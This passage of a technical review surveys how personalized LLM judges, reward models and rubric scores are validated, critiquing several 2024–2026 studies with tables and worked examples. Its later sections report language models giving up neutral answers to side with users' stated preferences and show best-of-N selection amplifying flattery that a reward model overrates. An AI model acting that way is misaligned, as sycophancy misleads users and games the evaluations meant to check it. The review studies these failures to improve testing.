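Lowmanstone and colleagues also expected larger errors for people who had given fewer answers, but found no significant effect. They suggest that users who withhold data are unlikely to get much worse predictions. This is hard to reconcile with Opt-ICL, which did worse on all four datasets when Sorensen and Choi removed most of a person's past judgments. Removing data is a more direct test than comparing people who happened to give different amounts. Lowmanstone and colleagues partly concede this, noting that their evidence is correlational. They also didn't use language models to make the predictions, because of the cost and because early trials showed no benefit, so their results may not apply to systems that read examples from a prompt.

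They advise dataset makers who want accurate models to write guidelines that increase agreement, but guidelines that told people what to prefer would defeat the purpose of personalized alignment.

### A sample results table

In a hypothetical study, 40 people judge the same 40 pairs of responses. A system learns from 20 of each person's answers and predicts the other 20. The consensus baseline predicts that each person will give the majority answer of the other 39. Before scoring any predictions, the tester identifies the ten people who disagreed with the majority most often in the answers used for learning.

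| | All 40 people | The 10 frequent dissenters | The other 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scored | 800 | 200 | 600 |
| Accuracy of consensus baseline | 72% | 58% | 77% |
| Accuracy of personalized system | 75% | 73% | 76% |
| Predicted departures that were right | 72 of 120 | 50 of 70 | 22 of 50 |
| Actual departures that the system found | 72 of 224 | 50 of 84 | 22 of 140 |
| Ceiling, from retests | 80–89% | 81–89% | 80–89% |

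The overall gain is 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent margin of error of at least 2.7 points, so on its own it would be weak evidence that personalization works. The system achieved between 18 and 38 percent of the possible gain.

The other columns are more informative. For the ten frequent dissenters, accuracy rises by 15 points, plus or minus about 8, and the system achieves roughly half to two thirds of the possible gain. Because the tester chose these people from their earlier answers, slips in the test half can't explain the result. For the other 30 people, fewer than half of the predicted departures were right. The one-point drop in their accuracy could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the system helps them.

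A developer could respond by making the system follow the consensus unless a person's past answers give strong evidence of a different taste. The developer would then have to test that rule on new people, because it came from the results for these 40. The full report should include each person's accuracy, the accuracy of the same system without personal information, and the DIC. It should also include results with fewer than 20 learning answers per person, because a new user won't start with that many.

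## Using a language model to judge for one person

A developer who changes a chatbot every week can't ask each user to judge every new response. The developer could instead use a personalized judge, an LLM that receives information about one person and predicts how that person would judge. Like any predictor, it needs to be checked against the person's own answers. Its errors matter more than an ordinary predictor's because testers then treat its verdicts as the person's own.

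### From personas to past judgments

The first personalized judges mostly received a persona, a short description of someone's age, country, job, religion and so on. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) tested whether this was enough by giving language models a real person's persona and two possible answers, and asking which one the person would choose. GPT-4, the best model on average, was right 72.8 percent of the time on PRISM's chatbot responses, 63.5 percent on opinion survey questions and 59.1 percent on reactions to distressing news articles. Random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Dong and colleagues blame the personas, which often lack the relevant facts. Knowing that someone is a doctor, for example, doesn't help much in predicting which drinks they like.

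They also asked the models to rate their certainty from 1 to 100. When GPT-4 gave a certainty of at least 80, it was right about 90 percent of the time on PRISM and 80 percent on the survey questions. But these cases made up only 12 and 16 percent of the total, respectively. On the rest, its accuracy was 70 and 60 percent.

High accuracy on the confident cases doesn't show that GPT-4's judgments depended much on information about the person. When Dong and colleagues cut the PRISM persona down to religion alone, overall accuracy stayed at about 73 percent, and GPT-4 was still right on 88 percent of the 92 confident cases. They explain that one of the two PRISM responses is often plainly better, whoever is judging. On the survey questions, though, the full persona raised accuracy from about 59 to 63 percent.

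Newer judges receive evidence of the person's own choices. The simplest method is to put some of the person's past judgments in the prompt as examples, sometimes with the person's reasons. Another method is to summarize those judgments. In *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (2026), a language model turns a user's past ratings into a short preference profile, which a judge then uses to rate new items.

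### What to compare the judge with

The PRISM result shows that a judge can be right about a person without having any information about them. Testers therefore need to score several predictors on the same held-out answers from the same person, and all the judges should use the same language model.

| Compare the personalized judge with | If the personalized judge does better |
|---|---|
| A generic judge, which sees only the request and the responses | The added material helps |
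| A judge that sees other people's histories, in the same amount and format | It helps because it comes from this person, and not only because examples clarify the task |
| The person's most common answer, repeated every time | The judge has learned more than a habit, such as usually answering "neutral" |

### PersonaJudge

In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) made all three comparisons. They had 21 professional annotators judge which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and 21 judge which was more harmless. Ten people did both tasks, so there were 32 annotators in total. Each judged 100 pairs per task, for 4,200 judgments in all, and could answer "neutral". The annotators then watched a replay of their screen and explained each choice aloud. Each judgment took just under a minute, and explaining it took about five more. Software also recorded their clicks, scrolling and mouse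 movements.

The personalized judge saw between one and eight of a person's judgments, drawn from a pool of 40, and predicted the person's other 60 judgments. It first predicted whether the person had a preference and then, if so, which response they preferred. The researchers tried four language models and four combinations of material.

| Predictor | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three answers | 33.3% | 33.3% |
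| Generic judge | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| The person's most common answer | about 50% | about 47% |
| Judge with past judgments | 48.9% | 50.1% |
| Judge with past judgments and screen activity | 45.7% | 49.2% |
| Judge with past judgments and reasons | 50.5% | 53.7% |
| Best recommended setup: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, eight judgments with reasons | 58.1% | 55.8% |

Recorded reasons helped most, while screen activity made the predictions worse. The recommended setup beat the same model's generic judge by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness. But the researchers chose it from 64 setups based on its accuracy on the same held-out answers, so it would probably do worse on new ones. The average gains across all 64 setups were 2.8 points on harmlessness and 1.4 on helpfulness.

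The 2.8-point average gain is misleading because it comes entirely from two of the 21 annotators. On harmlessness, the generic judges matched one of them only 12 percent of the time and the other 21 percent. Examples raised these figures to 53 and 45 percent. The other 19 annotators gained nothing on average, and accuracy for one of them fell from 62.5 to 51.6 percent. A generic judge that does much worse than chance is probably picking a winner whenever the person answers "neutral". Examples that include neutral answers can correct this without revealing anything about what the person values.

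Still, some of the benefit depended on having the right person's history. On the pairs that allowed the comparison, judges were right 47.7 percent of the time on harmlessness with the person's own history and 45.0 percent with other people's. On helpfulness, the figures were 51.5 and 47.1 percent. Both differences are statistically significant.

The personalized judges didn't do significantly better than always guessing the person's most common answer. The choice of examples may partly explain this. Where possible, the researchers showed the judge equal numbers of neutral answers and preferences in the first step, so the examples didn't reflect how often the person usually answered "neutral".

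He and colleagues also examined items on which an annotator disagreed with the majority. The judges correctly predicted about 36 percent of the annotators' answers to these items on both tasks. Always predicting the majority answer would get none right, so the researchers see this as a sign that the judges captured something about the individual annotators, though a weak one because random choice would get 33 percent.

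People who often answered "neutral" were harder to predict. The correlation between neutral answers and the judges' accuracy was −0.89 for helpfulness, though only −0.27 for harmlessness. People who often disagreed with the majority of the other annotators were also harder to predict, with correlations of −0.68 and −0.46. He and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from people's style of judgment rather than noise. But they didn't run a retest, as they acknowledge, and without one they can't rule out careless answers.

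### Experts who score business ideas

*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of judge on 3,109 expert scores. Language models had written 307 product ideas based on patents, and experts scored them on six qualities, such as innovativeness and market size. A generic judge received only the scoring guide. A pooled judge also received other experts' scores, and a personalized judge received up to nine scores from the expert whose scores it was predicting.

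The researchers first argue that the experts' disagreement is structured rather than random. The experts' agreement on exact scores, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was often near zero and sometimes negative. Agreement looked better when the researchers compared lists of the ideas each expert had scored above their own median. For this they used Jaccard similarity, the number of ideas on both experts' lists divided by the number on at least one.

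We can't compare these two measures directly, because alpha corrects for chance and Jaccard similarity doesn't. If two experts each pick 50 of 100 ideas at random, they will have about 25 in common and 75 between them. That is a similarity of one third, whereas alpha for random scores would be about zero. When each list contains exactly half of the ideas, a similarity of $J$ corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of

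$$\kappa = \frac{3J - 1}{1 + J}$$

The similarities in the study include 0.33, 0.43 and 0.71, which would mean kappas of about 0, 0.2 and 0.66. So experts agreed well on the best ideas in some cases and no better than chance in others. The conversion is rough, because tied scores can make the lists shorter than half the ideas, and shorter lists overlap less by chance. Shuffling each expert's scores many times would show how much overlap to expect by chance for lists of the actual lengths.

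Even strong agreement about the best ideas would show only that experts share some standards. To show that their disagreements are structured, researchers need evidence that each expert keeps differing from the others in the same ways. Researchers can't safely assume this, because the experts in the study by Lin and colleagues often changed their scores on a retest.

The comparison of judges is better evidence because it tests whether an expert's past scores predict new ones. The table shows the share of ideas in each expert's top half that the judge also put in its top half. Random choice would get about 50 percent.

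| Quality | Pooled judge | Personalized judge |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 59% | 64% |
| Technical validity | 46% | 62% |
| Innovativeness | 68% | 56% |
| Competitive advantage | 66% | 64% |
| Need validity | 61% | 62% |
| Market size | 49% | 67% |

Personalization helped a lot on technical validity and market size but hurt on innovativeness. An expert's strictness doesn't affect which ideas are in their top half, so the two large gains suggest the judge learned something about which ideas each expert favors.

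When researchers measure how well a judge predicts an expert's exact ratings, a personalized judge can also score higher by learning how strict the expert is. For example, one expert gave an idea for customizing medical-record software 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalized judge also gave it 2 and the pooled judge gave it 4, although the two judges described the idea in much the same way. Learning an expert's strictness helps a judge reproduce the expert's scores, but it doesn't help the judge choose between responses.

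Agreement remained low in absolute terms. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, alpha between the personalized judge and the experts ranged from −0.12 to 0.40, depending on the quality being judged, compared with −0.08 to 0.24 for the pooled judge.

Hirota and colleagues also compared the reasons the judges wrote. Experts who agreed more with each other had personalized judges that gave more similar reasons, with a correlation of 0.31. The researchers take this as evidence that the judges captured how experts evaluate ideas. But each judge gave its score before its reason, so similar scores alone could have led to similar reasons.

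Following Dong and colleagues, they discarded predictions with a stated confidence below 80. This threshold removed less than 0.32 percent of predictions for every quality and field, but it would have removed more than 80 percent of GPT-4's predictions on PRISM and the survey questions. Testers therefore can't reuse one model or task's confidence threshold for another.

### When judges like personalization more than people do

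*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined three steps a personalized chatbot might follow: inferring facts about a user from past conversations, choosing which facts matter for a new request, and using them in a response. Three recruited annotators checked the results of each step. The real conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

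In the first step, annotators found problems with an additional 22 percent of the inferred facts when the conversations were real rather than synthetic. More than half of the problems were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another case, the model took a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had five years of marketing experience. A judge given such a profile starts with false information about the person.

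Checking the facts first helps. A small classifier trained on the annotators' labels caught 93 percent of the problematic facts, but about 41 percent of the facts it flagged were fine. In a trial with 250 facts, sending the flagged ones back to the language model to revise raised the share that people accepted from 58 percent to more than 90 percent.

In the second step, annotators and five language models marked which facts should influence the response to a request. Each annotator marked about 20 percent of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40 to 60 percent. Agreement was higher among the models than among the annotators (average Cohen's kappa of 0.60 versus 0.43), but lower between models and annotators (0.30). A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about how a musical mode differs from a scale. Training it on the annotators' majority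 answers raised the share of its selections that matched theirs from 27 to 61 percent.

In the third step, the five models wrote responses using only facts that most annotators had marked as relevant. Annotators compared each response with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant no preference and higher ratings favored the personalized response. The same five models also served as judges.

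| Judge | Average rating | Correlation with annotators' average |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Every LLM judge rated personalization more favorably than the human annotators did. The annotators rated 54.6 percent of the personalized responses as equal to or worse than the generic ones.

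The correlations look poor, but people's ratings of these responses also varied a lot. Two annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.325. A fourth annotator who was like the other three would therefore have a correlation with their average of about

$$\frac{0.325\sqrt{3}}{\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.325}} \approx 0.44$$

The three best judges reached 71 to 86 percent of that value, so they ranked the responses only somewhat worse than another annotator would have. Llama 3.3 had the highest correlation and also the most inflated ratings. Such a judge might be useful for comparing two personalized chatbots but would be a bad choice for deciding whether personalization helps at all.

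Phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning" are one cause of inflated ratings, because they make a response look personalized even if the rest is generic. Several model judges gave higher ratings to responses that mentioned a fact about the user. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated such responses 0.39 points lower, and people's ratings hardly changed. The models that mentioned such facts most often in their own responses also tended to give the largest rating increases for them when judging, but five models is a small sample.

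None of the annotators were the users whose conversations supplied the facts, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that those users should ideally judge. Their study shows that outsiders don't share the LLM judges' preference for personalization, but the users might. In the memory study described earlier, however, people judging responses to their own requests didn't prefer personalization on average either, and an LLM judge predicted their choices poorly.

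### Why adding judges may not help

If judges made independent errors, a majority vote would correct many of them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine language models from seven model families. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

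$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. In the main dataset $\bar{\phi}$ was 0.391, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. With that correlation, even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for its best member. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94 percent. On two other datasets, the panel did 6.5 and 2.5 points worse than its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Using models from different companies didn't solve the problem of shared errors, because each of the three pairs with the most similar errors combined models from different companies. More sophisticated ways of combining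 the votes barely helped.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem when five LLM judges and three people rated chatbot answers in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Quality | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
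| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the last two qualities, which the study treats as subjective, judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. But they agreed much less with people, so their agreement with each other did not guarantee that they followed human standards. The gap was smaller for task quality, which has verifiable requirements.

Adding judges helped in this study, up to a point. Mukherjee and colleagues compared judges and a held-out person with the average rating of the other two people. For linguistic acceptability, their results convert to correlations of about 0.25 for a single judge, 0.38 for the average of five judges and 0.43 for the held-out person. They extrapolate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach only about 0.40. For task quality, two judges were enough to match the held-out person. A panel can therefore improve on a typical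 judge, but testers should also compare it with the best single judge, chosen using separate data.

Neither study tested personalized judges. Shared errors could be a greater problem for these judges, because they all read the same few facts about the person. If nine judges assume that software developers want technical detail, they could all be wrong about a particular developer. That developer's past judgments could correct the assumption, but adding more judges with the same information couldn't.

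### Ninety percent agreement with the wrong people

In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment*, Li, Zhong and Kamalloo (2026) used a personalized judge to test models on URS Bench, a collection of real users' questions. They had language models write user profiles from people's posts on the social network Bluesky. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, scored how well each response suited a given profile.

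To validate the judge, Li and colleagues asked nine computer science graduate students to compare pairs of responses. The students saw the question and the profile, and chose the response that was more personalized and useful. The researchers merged the 419 votes into majority labels, and the judge agreed with 90.14 percent of these labels (Cohen's kappa of 0.80). They conclude that the judge is a reliable stand-in for human preferences over personalized responses.

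The result shows that the judge and the students interpreted the profiles in similar ways, but not that either was right about what a user wants. Nobody asked the Bluesky users what they wanted, and the questions came from other people, so there was no single user whose preference the judge could match.

Outsiders can be poor substitutes for the person. Dong and colleagues had three strangers read a real person's persona and predict that person's answers to 300 survey questions. The strangers' majority vote was right 63.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3 percent of the time. Suppose that a judge agrees with such a majority on 90 percent of two-way choices. If its disagreements are unrelated to the strangers' mistakes, it matches the person

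$$0.90 \times 0.633 + 0.10 \times 0.367 \approx 0.61$$

or 61 percent of the time. Depending on where the disagreements fall, its real accuracy could be anywhere from 53 to 73 percent. The strangers on URS Bench may have been better or worse at this, but the 90 percent figure can't tell us.

As in the five-person example, validating against a majority vote can also penalize a judge for having learned the user's real taste.

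The comparisons may have been easy as well. They included responses from models before and after fine-tuning, which raised the judge's average score for one model from 5.6 to 7.3 out of 10. A judge that never saw the profile might have agreed with the students nearly as often, but Li and colleagues don't report testing one. A second LLM judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but this is weak support for the first judge because language models often make the same errors.

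### A validation checklist

1. **Ask the person.** Collect judgments from the people the judge will represent, on their own requests where possible. Let them answer that both responses are acceptable or that neither is.
2. **Hold answers back.** Keep some of each person's judgments out of the prompt, along with any others about the same request. Sixty held-out answers give a margin of about ±13 percentage points for one person's accuracy, so judging for a particular individual takes more than that.
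3. **Choose the setup on separate data.** Settle on the model, the prompt and the number of examples before scoring the held-out answers.
4. **Run the controls.** Give the same model no history, other people's histories and the person's own history. Also score the person's most common answer and, where several people judged the same items, the majority answer of the others.
5. **Look at the changed verdicts.** Find the cases where the person's history changed the generic judge's choice. For two-way choices, check that more than half of the changes are right.
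6. **Report accuracy for each person.** Give the absolute figures and say how many people the personalized judge serves worse than the generic one does.
7. **Repeat some items.** A retest shows how much of the remaining error a better judge could remove.
8. **Test for known biases.** Swap the order of the responses, and add an irrelevant mention of the user's interests to see whether the verdict changes.
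9. **Check stated confidence.** Report how often the judge is confident and how often it is then right. Score the generic judge on the same cases, in case they are easy for everyone.
10. **Diagnose failures.** Ask the judge and the person about separate qualities, as in JudgeProfile, to learn whether the judge misreads the responses or gives the qualities the wrong weight.
11. **Limit the judge to where it works.** If it doesn't beat the controls for some people or kinds of request, ask those people directly. Repeat the validation whenever the judge's model changes or the chatbot starts producing a different kind of response.

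## Testing personalized reward models and responses

Passing all these checks shows only that a judge can predict a person's choice between existing responses. An assistant has to write new responses, and the person may not like them.

### From predicting a choice to producing a response

Developers commonly use a reward model in one of two ways. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N candidate responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, developers train the language model to write responses that score higher, often with a method called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Both methods favor responses with unusually high scores. A response may get such a score because the user would love it, or because the reward model overrates it.

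Suppose a user dislikes flattery, but the reward model always scores a flattering response above an ordinary one and makes no other mistakes. If 5 percent of responses are flattering, a random pair contains one of each kind 9.5 percent of the time, so the reward model predicts 90.5 percent of the user's choices correctly. An assistant that picked responses at random would flatter the user 5 percent of the time. If it instead used the reward model to pick the best of 16 candidates, it would flatter the user 56 percent of the time, because that is how often at least one candidate is flattering. With 64 candidates, this rises to 96 percent.

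*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each of six general-purpose reward models preferred the response that suited a particular user. It then used each reward model to choose the best of 16 responses from a small language model and, separately, to train that language model with PPO. An LLM judge scored the resulting responses by how well they covered what the user wanted.

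| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Score, best of 16 | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork 8B | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork 1B | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork 3B | 66.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |
| None | – | 0.136 | 0.136 |

The least accurate reward model, which did little better than guessing, produced the second-best responses. Two reward models that were right about two thirds of the time made the language model worse than it had been before training. (The researchers had switched off the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model, which makes this kind of failure more likely.)

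Across six models, the rank correlation between accuracy and response quality was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Correlations this small could easily be chance with so few models, and dropping InternLM2 1.8B alone raises the best-of-16 correlation to 0.70. These results are weak evidence for Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will perform in practice. They defend the rankings by noting that each accuracy figure rests on roughly a thousand pairs per topic, which makes each model's accuracy precise but doesn't add any models to the comparison.

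Selection can also fail because a judge doesn't recognize the good candidates. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a judge that used a persona to choose among 64 candidates achieved 1 to 2 percent of the possible improvement, and a generic judge did no worse. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small model with a persona chose the better of two candidates 49.9 percent of the time. Using it to pick the best of 30 improved the result by 1.3 percent, while a reward model trained on users' data improved it by 15.5 percent. Both studies scored candidates by their word overlap with a reference text, so they don't show which candidates users would have liked.

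### Two benchmarks with nearly the same name

Two public benchmarks test personalized reward models on pairs of responses. Ryan and colleagues built PersonalRewardBench from Chatbot Arena and PRISM in 2025, and Ma and colleagues introduced Personalized RewardBench in 2026.

| | PersonalRewardBench | Personalized RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The response the user chose | The response written to meet the user's wishes |
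| Who judged the responses | The users themselves | Five annotators and a final checker |
| Size | 854 users, 18,043 pairs | 2,830 users, one pair each |
| Pairs that remain after filtering | Those that divide LLM judges | Those with a clear difference |
| Best scores | 75.9% (Arena), 68.1% (PRISM) | 72.4% to 75.9%, depending on the topic |

Ryan and colleagues started with real choices and filtered them heavily. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove requests that leave little room for taste, such as translations, and it was 83 percent accurate on examples they had labeled by hand. They then had five LLM judges compare the remaining responses and dropped the pairs on which all five agreed.

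Dropping those pairs makes the benchmark harder than everyday use. It also helps explain why LLM judges without information about the user score close to 50 percent, since the filter kept the pairs that such judges disagree about. The researchers also wanted to remove cases in which a user had picked nonsense by mistake. But the filter can also remove choices where a user with unusual tastes disagrees with all five judges, and personalization would matter most for those choices. In many of the remaining pairs, the user may have had almost no preference either. Users didn't repeat their choices to show how consistent they were, so the highest accuracy a judge could reach is unknown.

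The reward model in *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) scores highest. It infers a persona and scoring criteria from a user's past choices, then scores each response. It can do this several times and average the scores, and it can include scores based on similar users. The table shows results for models with 8 billion parameters.

| Predictor | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge without user information | 56.4% | 52.0% |
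| Trained reward model, same for everyone | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, eight scores from similar users | 66.9% | 57.7% |
| P-GenRM, eight scores from the user's own history | 73.6% | 65.8% |
| P-GenRM, 16 from the user and 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |

The third and fourth rows are the most useful to compare, because they use the same method and the same number of scores. Accuracy is 7 to 8 points higher with the user's own history than with similar users' histories, which is good evidence that the model learns something about the individual. P-GenRM's lead over the ordinary reward model is weaker evidence, because P-GenRM also reasons in writing before it scores. The last row is the best of ten settings, so it probably overstates the accuracy a little.

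Ma and colleagues took their questions from LaMP-QA, a dataset that lists about five things each person wanted the answer to cover. For each question, they had Gemini 3 Flash write one response that covered these things and another that avoided them. When annotators found fault with a response, the researchers had it rewritten. The people who had asked the questions did not judge the responses.

This procedure produces very clear pairs. Gemini 3 Flash got 98 to 99 percent right when it could see the list, so noise explains almost none of the errors. Real candidates are rarely this distinct, because each usually covers some of what a user wants.

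In Ma and colleagues' study, annotators rated the rejected responses 0.4 to 0.7 points less helpful than the correct ones on a five-point scale, although the researchers say the two differ only in how well they suit the person. A simple classifier that used only function words, such as "the" and "of", also identified the correct response 61 to 65 percent of the time. Paraphrasing the responses hardly changed the reward models' accuracy, so the models probably don't rely on wording, but they may still be detecting general quality.

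The best scores, also from Gemini 3 Flash, support that suspicion. The model had no information about the user, so its scores show how often a person's wishes match what makes an answer good for anyone. No model scored above 76 percent on any of the three topics. Giving general reward models the user's past questions made them less accurate. Training another model to turn those questions into a list of likely wishes recovered the loss and often improved on the original score.

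Ma and colleagues treat the remaining gap of more than 20 points as room for improvement. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because the near-perfect score came from a model that had the answer key. A personalized model gets ten past questions, which may contain no information about what the user wants this time.

### Scoring with personal rubrics

The lists in LaMP-QA are personal rubrics, sets of yes-or-no criteria for what one person wants. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, score a response by the share of the user's $m$ rubrics that it satisfies:

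$$S = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_m}{m}$$

Here $s_j$ is 1 if the response satisfies rubric $j$ and 0 if it doesn't.

A language model writes the rubrics from the user's past texts. For example, an invented user, Dana, has written five product reviews. The model proposes five rubrics and checks each against all five reviews. Every review gives its verdict first, mentions the price, stays under 120 words and names a flaw, but only three contain a joke. Under a strict rule, the model keeps only rubrics that every past text satisfies, so it drops the one about jokes. An assistant then drafts two new reviews for Dana, one using her past reviews and one without them.

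| Rubric | Personalized draft | Generic draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the verdict first | Yes | No |
| Mentions the price | Yes | Yes |
| Has fewer than 120 words | Yes | Yes |
| Names a flaw | No | No |
| Score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The score of 0.75 means little without the generic draft's 0.50 for comparison, because personalization accounts for only one of the three satisfied rubrics. The score also weights every rubric equally, even if Dana would never publish a review that mentions no flaws and hardly cares about length.

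A rubric that fits one user's writing can easily fit everyone else's. When Qiu and colleagues trained their rubric writer only to produce rubrics that the user's own text satisfied, nearly all the AI-written reviews satisfied them too. The researchers therefore rewarded it for rubrics on which the user's text scored higher than imitations. The table shows how often a text satisfied all of a user's rubrics after this change, a stricter standard that both of Dana's drafts would fail.

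| Text | Amazon reviews | Reddit posts | News headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the user | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |
| Best AI imitation | 90.5% | 77.0% | 81.4% |
| AI without the user's history | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |

These rubrics easily separate a user's writing from generic text, but barely separate it from a good imitation. The imitations may closely match the user's writing, or the rubrics may leave out differences the user would notice.

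Only the users could confirm that the rubric scores match their preferences, and they didn't judge any of the responses. The rubrics describe how people write, which may differ from what they like to read. Someone who posts long stories on Reddit may still want short answers from a chatbot. Before relying on rubric scores, testers should show users pairs of responses without the scores and check that they usually choose the higher-scoring one.

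### Responses that match a person's values

A profile can also come from a questionnaire. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of 19 basic values, which include achievement, security and caring for others. From 959 Americans who had completed a 57-item questionnaire, they selected 152 with very different priorities. They also had a language model write 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict.

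For each scenario, the system multiplies each value's relevance to the scenario (0, 0.5 or 1) by how far the user rates that value above or below their own average. It then emphasizes the two values with the highest products. For example, if a dilemma involves achievement and security, and the user rates achievement 1.5 points above their average and security 0.5 below, the response should lean toward achievement.

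A second language model rated how strongly each response expressed the relevant values, and these ratings were correlated with the user's profile. A third model rated the reasoning from 1 to 5.

| Information or method | Correlation with profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No user information | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| All 19 values in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
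| Two selected values, plus training for each value | 0.52 | 3.4 |

Selecting the relevant values worked better than supplying all of them, and demographics didn't help. How well the strongest method worked depended on the user's most important value, with correlations from 0.41 to 0.61. People who put power and status first were among the hardest to match, perhaps because models lean toward caring and cautious advice by default.

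The 152 people never saw the advice written for them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh chose this design because they thought users' judgments would depend on other qualities of the response as well as how well it fit their values. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method can express chosen values, but it can't show that people want advice that expresses their own values. For example, an ambitious person who asks about working fewer hours may want a view different from their own.

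Separate groups of people checked the automatic ratings. One group of 51 people rated the two selected values as slightly more prominent in the personalized responses than in ordinary ones, by 0.19 points on a six-point scale. They saw only responses from the version that names two values in the prompt, so their ratings don't confirm the results of the strongest method. Another 52 people rated the quality of the reasoning. They had completed the values questionnaire, so the researchers could have asked which response they would rather receive, but they asked only about the logic.

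### What personalization can cost

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, looked for harm instead of fit. They gave 13 models a user profile, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither, and measured three problems:

- Irrelevant personalization: the response brings in personal details that have no bearing on the question.
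- Narrowed answers: the response leaves out options that would be useful to this user.
- Sycophancy: the response gives up a neutral position to side with the user.

The table averages the scores of the 13 models. Higher is better, and 100 is the best possible score.

| Information about the user | Avoids irrelevant details | Includes useful options | Avoids siding with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
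| None | 100 | 81 | 87 |
| Memories | 95 | 55 | 67 |
| Profile | 51 | 43 | 31 |
| Profile and memories | 54 | 40 | 25 |

Profiles hurt performance more than memories did, perhaps partly because the system put the profile into every prompt but retrieved memories only when it determined they were needed. The effect also varied greatly between models. With a profile, GPT-5.4 mini still scored 97 for avoiding irrelevant details, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 100 to 12. On ordinary tests of arithmetic and knowledge, adding a profile lowered accuracy by up to 4.3 points.

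These scores come mostly from LLM judges, although six people checked a sample and agreed with 84 to 90 percent of the judgments. The profiles were unusually complete, with ten attributes including mental health, and the memories were synthetic. The averages therefore reflect a stress test, and everyday use may cause less harm.

An experiment with reversed preferences gives clearer evidence of sycophancy. When the researchers changed a profile so that the user favored B instead of A, 94.8 percent of the responses switched sides too. Asking models to first consider whether they needed the personal information mainly fixed the superficial problem of irrelevant details. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for avoiding such details rose from 22 to 81, but its scores rose only from 22 to 36 for useful options and from 0 to 21 for not siding with the user.

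Language models can also apply stored preferences when they should ignore them. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, give the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to fall asleep to. When the right decision was to ignore a preference, people did so 86 percent of the time and four language models did so 6 to 38 percent of the time, even though the models were instructed to consider whether each preference applied.

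A test that rewards agreement with the user can score these failures as successes. Suppose a user who dreams of owning a home asks whether buying is cheaper than renting for a two-year stay, and renting is cheaper. The user's profile produces three rubrics: be brief, be encouraging and respect the user's wish to own a home. A brief, encouraging response that wrongly recommends buying satisfies all three and scores 1.00, while one that gives the correct figures satisfies only two and scores 0.67.

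Asking the user doesn't fully solve the problem, because the user may prefer the wrong answer too. Users also can't tell that an option was left out if nobody showed it to them. Wang and colleagues found that people's ratings of usefulness didn't fall in proportion to the measured changes in behavior. Testers should therefore check facts, omissions and one-sidedness separately from users' choices.

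### Controls for an end-to-end test

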